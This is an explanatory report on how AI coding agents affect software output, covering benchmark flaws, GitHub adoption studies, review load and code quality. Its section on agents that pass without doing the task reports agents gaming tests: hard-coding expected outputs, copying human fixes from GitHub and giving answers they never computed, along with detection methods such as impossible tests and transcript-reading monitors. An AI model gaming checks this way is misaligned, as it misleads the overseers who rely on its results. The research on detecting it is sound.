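This matters for METR's result because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If some of those patches were good, the maintainers' scores should be higher and the gap smaller. METR showed maintainers 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. That is reassuring, but METR didn't pick the 31 patches at random. The uncertainty doesn't affect the finding that maintainers reject about half of the patches that pass, which is based only on patches they reviewed.

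OpenAI's other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible from the description. In one, the tests require a setting that the issue doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. A pass in such cases reflects memorization as well as skill. Mercor, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 95.9% on the original benchmark and 78.7% on Mercor's extended version. Memorization may account for some of the drop, but the added problems may also be harder.

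OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Over eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that an incomplete solution can pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. On others, models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

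Stricter tests catch more faults, but they still misjudge some patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 90 agent patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All of them had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 60 failed a tougher set. The researchers reviewed the patches by hand and judged eight of those 60 to be correct. Seven had failed over a detail that the issue never specified, such as the wording of a message. Three of the 30 patches that had passed both sets turned out to be wrong.

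### Agents that pass without doing the task

An agent can also pass tests without trying to solve the problem, which is called reward hacking. For example, it can write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. SWE-bench makes this difficult by hiding its tests, but in METR's 2025 comparison some agents found the human solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs.

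A pass alone doesn't reliably show whether an agent cheated, so some researchers use tests that an honest agent can't pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) includes one test with a wrong expected answer in each programming problem, so every correct solution fails that test. The instructions forbid the agent to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and tell it to stop and explain if it can't complete the task as specified. Honest agents fail the faulty test regardless of skill, so an agent whose code passes it has almost certainly cheated.

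*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often agents reach an answer without doing the work, across 97 tasks. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models did so in roughly one run in eight, and a model listed as GPT-Sol did so in half of its runs. Usually the agent gave a value that matched the correct answer but appeared in nothing it had run or read. Among the runs the benchmark recorded as passes, this was true of 1 in 22 for Opus and 10 in 21 for GPT-Sol. A language model made most of these judgements, but the researchers checked all 63 findings against Sonnet and GPT-Sol by hand and upheld every one. The number of passes is small, and the rates could be quite different for everyday programming.

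Gaming a test is a different problem from doing honest work badly. When a patch is honest but clumsy, the tests still show which parts work, and a reviewer's comments can help to finish it. METR's estimate of 26 minutes of repairs makes sense only for this kind of work. When an agent has gamed the tests, passing them doesn't show whether the code works, and the reviewer may have to start again. Adding tests helps to catch honest mistakes, but an agent that games tests can game the new ones too.

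Detecting gaming usually requires looking at how the agent worked as well as what it submitted. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) did this for 1,300 long runs, using a language model to read the full record of each run and give it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Honest engineering scores near 0, even when it fails. A first dubious step, such as opening a file of solutions, scores about 0.3, and a finished product that deliberately bypasses the checks scores 0.85 or more.

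### What a passing test establishes

If code passes a hidden test written by someone who knows the project, on a problem the model hasn't seen before, it gives the right result in the cases the test covers. For the invoice button, the test might show that a $120 invoice appears as $120 in the spreadsheet. It wouldn't show whether a refund comes out correctly, whether the agent duplicated code the company already had, or whether any customer wanted the button.

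Agents often write the tests as well as the code, so a passing test may prove very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests from five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. A test without a check runs the code and passes as long as nothing crashes. Running the tests on the old code, where the fault is still present, exposes many of these weak tests, and Cognition uses this method in FrontierCode. A test that also passes on the old code can't detect the fault.

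*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to speed up slow code. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the code before the fix, so they could not show that the fix had made it faster. The researchers then measured the speed of 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Maintainers had been selective about the agents' fixes, merging 41% of them compared with 80% of those by people. But a reviewer can't tell how fast code runs by reading it, and the researchers suggest that agents supply a measurement that the maintainer can repeat before deciding.

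## From lines of code to released software: 100,000 GitHub developers

Merged code reaches customers only once it is released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects, to measure how much of the extra code written with AI ends up in released software. They estimate that adopting three successive generations of AI tools multiplies the lines of code a developer changes by about 17, but multiplies releases by only about 1.3.

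### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete suggests the next few lines while a developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. GitHub launched the first widely used version, Copilot, in June 2022. Synchronous agents, such as Claude Code running on a developer's own computer, followed in early 2025. They edit several files, run the code and correct their own mistakes while the developer watches and approves the changes. Asynchronous agents, such as GitHub's coding agent and OpenAI's Codex, work alone on a task the developer assigns and return a finished pull request. Some tools can now work synchronously or asynchronously, depending on how closely the developer supervises them.

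The researchers needed to know when each person began using a tool. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, gave them subscription and usage records for autocomplete and for Copilot's synchronous agent. For Claude Code, they searched public projects for CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions the agent reads at the start of a session, and used the date of a developer's first edit to one as the adoption date. Asynchronous agents leave a recognisable mark on the pull requests they open, so the researchers used the date of the first marked request. The largest groups were about 57,000 users of GitHub's asynchronous agent and 41,000 users of Codex.

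### How the matched event study works

Suppose a developer first uses Claude Code on 10 September 2025. The researchers look for people who opened a pull request on 10 September 2024 and never adopted any of the tools in the study. From these they choose the person whose commits over the previous 11 weeks most closely match the adopter's. They then follow both people for 30 weeks, the adopter in 2025 and 2026 and the other person in 2024 and 2025.

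The study measures each person's output against their own average in the 11 weeks before the adoption date. If the adopter goes from four commits a week to ten, their output is 2.5 times its earlier level. If their match goes from four to five, the figure is 1.25. The estimated effect for this pair is the difference, 1.25, or 125% of earlier output. The study averages this difference over all pairs and relies on weeks 21 to 30, because almost everyone has a burst of activity when first trying a new tool.

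The comparison with the year before is unusual, but it avoids two problems with comparing adopters to developers who showed no sign of using AI in 2025. Those developers may be using it privately, which would make the effect of the tools look too small. Developers who really do avoid AI may also be less active, like the non-users of Copilot in the company described in *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding*, which would make the effect look too large. The drawback of using the year before is that the estimated effect also includes anything else that raised adopters' output during 2025 but had no equivalent in 2024, such as better chatbots.

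### The effects at each stage

The table gives the estimated rise in a developer's weekly output at each stage. A repository is the store of code for one project.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three, as a multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% | 3.9 |
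| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests opened | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | no estimate | 1.3 |

The last column is one plus the sum of the three effects. For commits, that is 1 + 0.359 + 1.091 + 0.336, or about 2.8. There is no estimate of asynchronous agents' effect on releases because these agents can't publish a release themselves.

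Adding the effects is a simplification, since the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. If the later group already used autocomplete, the gains should multiply, and commits would reach 3.3 times their original level instead of 2.8, and releases 1.33 times instead of 1.31. But the gains may also overlap. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), which compares projects instead of people, found that agents raised commits by 36% in projects where they were the first AI tool. In projects that already used an AI-assisted code editor, the rise was 3%, too small to distinguish from chance.

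The 17.3 is an average of percentage changes in which a small project counts as much as a large one, so it also doesn't mean that these developers together produced 17 times as much code. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits (112 instead of 101). In the study's data, the tenth of developers who had changed the most lines before adopting synchronous agents changed 3% fewer lines afterwards. The tenth with the most commits made 12% more, and the tenth with the most releases showed no clear change.

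Leaving out the top and bottom tenths cuts the effect of synchronous agents on lines from 741% to between 400% and 459%, depending on the weighting. The effects on commits and releases hardly fall. Agents also tend to write longer code for the same job, so some of the drop in effect from lines to files comes from padding. Commits are a safer starting point, and the drop from 2.8 to 1.3 is still large. The average commit didn't get shorter after developers adopted AI, which suggests they weren't inflating their commit counts by splitting work into smaller pieces.

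The rise in releases, 20% overall, varied widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and by 38% among those who adopted GitHub's asynchronous agent. They didn't rise among Codex users, although these developers changed almost nine times as many lines in the work they committed themselves. Different kinds of people chose each tool, so these figures aren't a fair ranking of the products.

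GitHub-wide totals show a similar pattern. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5% of all public commits. Merged pull requests and new repositories both began growing faster than their earlier trends around the start of 2025, and pull requests accelerated more.

### Checks for bias

People often install a new tool when they are about to start a busy stretch of work, so the extra work can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The researchers first checked whether adopters' activity was already rising relative to that of their matches before the adoption date, and found that it wasn't at any of the six stages. A gradual build-up of activity is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check can't rule out that a developer began a new project and installed a new tool in the same week.

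To test for that, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription with extra features) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). The Docker test is especially useful because the researchers dated Docker's adoption as they did Claude Code's, by the first edit to a particular file. People edit such files only when they are working, so the weeks that follow may look busy even if the tool has no effect.

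Both tools produced a burst of activity that soon faded. After 21 to 30 weeks, GitHub Pro users made 14% more commits, which could easily be chance, and Docker users made 23% more. Docker may itself help developers, so Demirer and colleagues treat the 23% as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% increase for synchronous agents leaves 86 percentage points, so a busy spell can't easily explain the rise in commits.

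The same subtraction weakens the estimates for releases. Docker users had 12.4% more releases, compared with 20.3% for users of synchronous agents. The difference of about 8 points could be chance, given standard errors of 4.7 and 2.6 points. The Docker figures also shrink from 183% for lines to 23% for commits and 12% for releases, even though Docker doesn't write code. So part of the pattern probably comes from busy spells or from the way the study measures change.

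Synchronous agents had much larger effects than these two tools at every stage. The paper says the same of AI in general, but autocomplete had a smaller effect than Docker on files, pull requests and releases. The finding that agents raise coding much more than releases still holds, because subtracting the Docker figures makes the drop from commits to releases steeper. But it is uncertain whether AI raised releases at all.

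Experiments have also measured the effect of autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly chose who got Copilot, or who got it first. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests. Demirer and Musolff worked on both this study and the later one, which describes its 36% rise in commits as consistent with the experiments.

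However, the 26% is for pull requests and the 36% is for commits. When each measure is compared with its counterpart, the match is weaker:

| Effect of autocomplete | Experiments | GitHub study |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +13.6% | +35.9% |
| Pull requests | +26.1% | +11.0% |

In the experiments, pull requests rose more than commits, the opposite of what the GitHub study found. The experimental figures have standard errors of about 10 points, so the order could be due to chance. They support the conclusion that autocomplete helps developers do more, but they don't confirm that the gain shrinks between writing code and releasing software.

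### A model of the bottleneck

The researchers explain the shrinking gains as what economists call a weak-link problem. In their model, each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and effort at the stage itself. A pull request needs commits and someone to assemble them into a coherent proposal. A release needs finished code and someone to decide that it is ready. If AI multiplies the code but the people at the later stages do no more than before, only part of the gain reaches those stages.

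How much an increase in one input raises output depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If σ is close to 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so ten extra pull requests are worthless without ten extra reviews. As long as σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits output. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

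Suppose the output of one stage rises by a factor *A* and effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then rises by this factor:

*[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

The number θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the work it receives. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in incoming work raises the stage's output by about 0.5%.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ set to 0.5 for illustration, doubling the incoming work makes *A^ρ* equal to 2⁻³, or 0.125. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21. Doubling the code therefore raises the next stage's output by 21%. An eightfold increase raises it by 26%. With an unlimited increase, the first term falls to zero and the result is 0.5^(−1/3), which is also a 26% gain after rounding. Almost all the possible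 gain comes from the first few-fold increase in code, and after that only more effort at the later stage can raise output much further.

This limit is very sensitive to σ. With the same θ, unlimited code could at most double the next stage's output if σ were 0.5, and could raise it at most eightfold if σ were 0.75. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no limit.

To estimate the two numbers, the researchers used only the autocomplete results, because autocomplete helps directly with just one stage, writing lines. They started from the 228% rise in lines, applied the formula five times in a row, and looked for the θ and σ that came closest to the measured effects. The best fit was a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25. Using those rounded values, the formula gives the following:

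| Stage | Measured effect of autocomplete | Effect from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Repositories | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the gains possible from faster typing. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, which exceeds this limit. If both the model and that estimate are right, agents must be helping at later stages too. The pull request results fit this explanation. Asynchronous agents open pull requests themselves, and their effect on pull requests (72%) is about twice their effect on commits (34%). As tools take over more of the later work, the gap between code and releases could narrow.

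The estimate of σ is much less certain than the general idea. The researchers fitted two numbers to five measurements, assumed that neither number varies between stages, and held human effort fixed, although in practice a developer who saves an hour on coding can spend it on testing. They call the model highly stylised and its results suggestive.

The estimate of σ may also be too low, because it depends on a 228% rise in lines that may be overstated. Both of the tools without AI showed rises of about 180%. Gains shrink at every stage even when σ is exactly 1, so the evidence for a lower σ is that most of the loss comes at the first step, between lines and files. If the true rise in lines was much smaller, that loss was smaller too, and σ could be closer to 1.

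The practical advice doesn't depend on the exact number. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. Some companies are shorter of reviewers than others, but any company in which people still do part of the work should expect its output to grow more slowly than its code. This is one reason why the amount of code Anthropic merges is a poor guide to how much faster its research is going.

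### What the release count leaves out

A release is much closer to the user than a commit, but counting releases ignores how much each one contains. For each week, the study takes all the repositories a developer has committed to in the past 12 weeks and counts how many published at least one release. A release that contains the invoice button and ten other features counts the same as one that corrects a spelling mistake. If AI lets teams put more into each release, the count won't show it.

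The release count can also rise without any project releasing software more often. A developer who starts contributing to a second project gets credit for that project's releases, even if someone else does nearly all the work. Synchronous agents raised the number of repositories people worked on by 25.5% and the number of releases by 20.3%, so wider participation could account for much of the increase in releases.

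The release figures leave out everyone who had no releases in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool, because the study divides each person's output by their earlier average and can't divide by zero. For synchronous agents, the release estimate covers about 12% of the adoptions in the commit estimate. Someone who used Claude Code to finish and publish a first program isn't included, although agents may make the most difference in such cases. The people who remain are probably more experienced and active, and the study found that active developers gain less from AI. Some of the drop between commits and releases may therefore come from comparing different groups of people.

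The study doesn't directly measure software quality. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* partly fills this gap by running an automatic checker over each project's code. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, warnings about possible faults rose by 18% and code complexity by 35%, after allowing for project size. More complex code is harder to change, so some of the extra releases may create later work that the release count doesn't include.

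The study also misses software that companies keep private. Internal GitHub records for November 2025 show that the study's method finds only 24% of the people who use GitHub's asynchronous agent, because the rest use it only in private repositories. Among the people it finds, 73% of agent use is public, but these people may differ from the other 76%. The accounting company, for instance, would keep its code private and could put the new button on its website without publishing a release on GitHub.

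### New apps and their users

To find out whether people use the additional software, Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

The number of new apps rose most clearly at Apple. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month appeared there from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. On Google Play, new apps fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, but the increase began in 2024, before coding agents were common. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

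The researchers then added up how much use each month's new apps received in their first three months. Google and Chrome publish approximate numbers of installations or users. Apple doesn't, so the researchers counted ratings. If people had used the additional apps, the total should have grown along with the number of apps. Between 2024 and 2025, the total stayed roughly level for Apple and Google Play and fell for Chrome, where it had already been declining.

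Users may have gained even though the total stayed flat. Someone who replaces a general fitness app with one designed for rowers, for example, may be better off without spending more time on apps. The researchers looked for such gains by measuring the share of new apps that reach even a small audience. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. On Google Play, the share of apps with under 100 downloads rose by less.

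The paper concludes in one place that this rules out gains from better-matched apps, and in another that the evidence doesn't strongly support such gains. The weaker conclusion is right, because the number of apps that find users can rise even as their share of the total falls. If Apple's monthly total went from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen from 10,500 to 14,000.

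Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat total. One is that many of the new apps aren't very good. AI has made it easy to write and publish an app, but developers still have to test it, polish it and adapt it to what people want, and some now publish without doing so. The other is that people's attention is limited. Search results and recommendations have room for only so many apps, so when twice as many compete, each gets less use on average, even if the new ones are as good as the old ones.

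The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Data on how long people keep the apps they install would help. If quality is the problem, the few people who find the new apps should delete them sooner than people deleted earlier apps. If attention is the problem, they should keep them about as long.

Use may also take longer to grow. Three months is a short time for a new app to become known, and its developers may need several rounds of feedback to improve it. The study's data end in May 2026, so it could follow the apps from the steepest part of the increase only briefly.

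Later figures show no surge in use so far. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that downloads rose by just 2% as new releases doubled.

App stores are a harsh test because a new app has to attract people who have never heard of it. The accounting company's customers already have its program open, so they are much more likely to see a new button.

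## Reviewing and maintaining what agents write

When an agent writes the invoice button in a few minutes, people still have to read the code before merging it and fix it if it goes wrong. The formula for net delivered value includes this work as review and rework costs, but a count of merged pull requests leaves it out. The most detailed evidence on review comes from a company that made this count its target.

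### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its several hundred engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure would be merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company sells a customer-support platform to businesses. It paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting licences or tokens, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

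The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Staff turnover doesn't explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output by slightly more. Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

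To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after first using the tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output jumped by about 12% when developers started, then rose with the amount of AI-written code they had accumulated. At April 2026 levels of use, the two effects together raise output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers with no recorded AI use also produced more in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell whether AI caused that too, for example through automated reviewers. They therefore estimate that AI raised the company's output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times what it would otherwise have been.

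The lower figure is uncertain because more than two-thirds of it comes from accumulated use, and productive developers would accumulate AI-written code faster even if AI didn't make them more productive. Two stricter methods, which treat adoption as a single step, give increases of 14% and 18%, but either could be due to chance. However, the comparison may understate the effect, because about a third of the developers listed in the usage logs as never having adopted AI had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

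The researchers found little sign of busywork, although a target like this one can encourage it, since the easiest way to double a count of pull requests is to cut each one in half. Output rose by only about 10% at the date of the email, and pull requests got longer: the median rose from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers were active on about one more day a month and did more in the evenings and at weekends, but the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, increased their output most, by about 86% after adopting the tools.

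These checks are reassuring about deliberate gaming but provide less evidence about value. Longer pull requests may not contain more work, since agents' code tends to be wordy. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, while new features grew 2.1-fold. Some of those fixes may have repaired faults that agents had introduced, but the researchers couldn't check because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They did find that, after allowing for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with another feature.

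### How the company's reviewers coped

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total grew as these shares fell, the table converts them into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the mandate.

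| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 145 |
| None | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the mandate. So reviewers seem to have done as much detailed work as before, and nearly all the additional code got a silent approval or no human review. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but reviewers probably didn't read twice as much code with the same care. Automated reviewers covered more of the code, going from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

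Review also became slower for the changes that were still reviewed. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They received 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The number of rounds may differ in other projects, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code.

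A manager watching the company's overall speed could easily have missed the problem. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure then fell because more pull requests were merged without written comments. Among those that did receive written comments, the slowest tenth took more than 114 hours at the peak and still more than 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

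It isn't clear that this lowered quality. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. If quality did hold up, much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, and dropping it was a real saving. But reversals are a crude, short-term measure. He and colleagues had no data on outages, customer complaints, or how hard the code will be to change in two years. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

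### What happens to agents' code after a merge

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code for longer, in 182 public projects that used agents regularly between May 2025 and May 2026. They identified agents' commits by the names and signatures the tools leave, then traced every added line until a later commit changed or deleted it. They also classified the purpose of each later commit, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They compared the agents' lines with lines that people added to the same projects.

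By the end of the study, 76% of the agents' lines were still intact, compared with 66% of the human ones. This comparison favors the agents, because their lines were newer on average and had had less time to be replaced. A hazard ratio is fairer because it compares how fast lines of the same age are replaced. A ratio of 1.5 means agents' lines are replaced at a rate 50% higher than human lines. The estimates also adjust for differences between projects and types of file.

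| Reason for changing the line | Agents' lines relative to human lines | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Reversal of an earlier change | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

Agents' code lasts about as long as human code, but bug fixes replace it more often. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones, a difference that is large as a ratio but small in absolute terms. In the invoice example, increasing the hour of rework by half would cost another $50, which is small compared with the $760 gain. The estimates for security fixes and reversals are too imprecise to support a conclusion.

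People made more than half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents, and agents made the rest. When the agents' share of a project's code rose by ten percentage points, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a correction rose by about 9%. A security scanner raised serious warnings 1.5 times as often per line of agents' code, though scanners also raise false alarms.

The true difference could be larger or smaller. Developers often paste in AI-written code without recording that they did, so some of the lines labeled human came from a model, which would shrink the measured gap. But a bug fix can change a line that had nothing wrong with it, and agents may work more in the parts of a project where bugs are common.

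In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. This may be because agents in these projects did mainly repetitive, well-defined work. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, developers who later extended code written with AI help had no more trouble with it than with other code. These results suggest that whether agents create extra repair work depends on where and how a team uses them.

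### Cursor and the cost of complexity

Code can become harder to work with before anyone finds a bug in it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated adoption by the first commit to a Cursor configuration file. It compared these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but had similar activity histories and used the same programming language.

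In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines as they would have otherwise. This gain had disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 29% and commits by only 3%, which could be chance. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score that increases with nested conditions and other features that make code hard to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted.

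Part of this contrast arises because lines added are counted per month, while complexity is a total for the whole codebase, so one busy month raises it for good. But the researchers controlled for project size, so having more code doesn't fully explain the complexity.

They argue that the complexity caused the slowdown, which is plausible because developers need longer to change tangled code safely. In a further analysis, projects with more warnings and more complex code in one month added fewer lines in the next. But the gain may have faded for simpler reasons. Some teams probably tried Cursor and stopped, leaving the configuration file behind. Others may have installed it at the start of a busy spell, as some Docker users probably did in Demirer and colleagues' study. The lasting rise in complexity is therefore better established than its effect on speed.

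The tools in this study are now old, and half the projects had three or fewer contributors. But *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* also found an increase in complexity, of about the same size, with newer autonomous agents.

### Configuration files and lower quality costs

Projects varied widely around these averages, and some of the damage may be avoidable. Many teams commit instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which might require the agent to give every fixed number a name or to run the code checker before it declares a task finished. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the projects from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* by whether they had committed any such files. The table shows how projects changed after adopting an agent as their first AI tool.

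| Change after adopting an agent | No configuration files | Configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Code-checker warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with configuration files as in projects without them, with no clear loss of speed. These files are a few pages of instructions that take little effort to write, so even a modest real effect would make them worthwhile.

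There are good reasons to doubt that the files themselves made the difference. Projects that had them were already more popular and more active, and probably had stricter habits. Their developers may also have used better models. Most of the files weren't in place at the start, since only 3.8% of the configured projects in this comparison had committed their first file before the month in which they adopted an agent. Some teams may have written rules because the agent's code was already causing problems, in which case the comparison understates the benefit.

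The gap between the groups is also statistically weak. Each increase in complexity is clearly above zero, but the difference between them is only about 1.3 times its standard error if we treat the two estimates as independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their results hypothesis-generating, which is about right. A trial that gave such files to a random half of a company's projects would cost little and settle most of these doubts.

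### Merges without a human reviewer

METR asked maintainers to read patches that had passed their tests, and the maintainers rejected about half. A merge is informative if someone has read the code this way, but otherwise it may mean little more than that the tests passed or that someone clicked the merge button.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 pull requests by agents that were merged in public projects between early May and early June 2026. In 44% of them, no human other than the author had reviewed the code. Review rates differ so much between tools that merge rate is an unreliable way to rank them. Projects merged 92% of Claude Code's pull requests and 66% of Cursor's, but a human reviewer had looked at only 33% of the merged Claude Code changes in the sample, compared with 88% for Cursor. Some of Claude Code's lead may come from developers who approve their own work.

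The rates for each tool are rough because the sample has only 230 pull requests spread over six agents. The lack of a reviewer also doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A developer who runs Claude Code on a laptop may check every line before opening the pull request, and GitHub has no record of it.

Larger samples show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects, merged or not, and finds no recorded human involvement in the review of 84% of them. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 364 merged agent pull requests and found neither feedback that led to a revision nor edits by the reviewer in 79% of them. This was true of nearly all the pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, but of fewer than half of those by GitHub's Copilot.

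Skipping review can be sensible where mistakes do little harm. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that sometimes merge without review do so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, but only 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the rate is roughly 8 to 14% whatever the type. But tests are a poor choice for skipping review, because Banik found many weak ones in agents' pull requests.

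The same study found that public projects are becoming more careful. In May 2025, 34% of projects with agents' pull requests merged all of them without review. By February 2026, only 13% did. Companies may be moving in the other direction. The *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reports a 31% rise in pull requests merged without any review, human or automated, as teams went from low to high AI use.

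Some evidence suggests that merging code without review leads to more work later. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines were changed about 6% faster, relative to human lines, for each additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. But this result is barely statistically significant, and it covers all changes, including improvements. Together, the six project characteristics they tested explain just 6% of the variation between projects. They also write that weak testing is linked to faster changes in agents' code, but their own estimate, which could be due to chance, shows faster changes in projects that do more work on tests.

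### Churn figures from vendors

The most alarming numbers on rework come from companies that sell measurement tools. One of them, Faros, reports that code churn rose by 861% in teams with high AI use, based on two years of data from 22,000 developers. It defines churn as lines deleted divided by lines added in merged code over a quarter, so a team that deletes 5 lines for every 100 it adds has a churn of 5%.

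High churn can mean that developers accepted bad code and then had to throw it out. It can also mean that a team finally replaced an old system or polished code it had never been happy with. Bill Atkinson's minus 2,000 lines at Apple would have produced very high churn. Faros lists these possibilities and acknowledges that its data can't separate them. That would require knowing how old the deleted lines were and why somebody deleted them. Xia and Miller traced this kind of history and found no clear overall difference in how fast agents' and human code is replaced.

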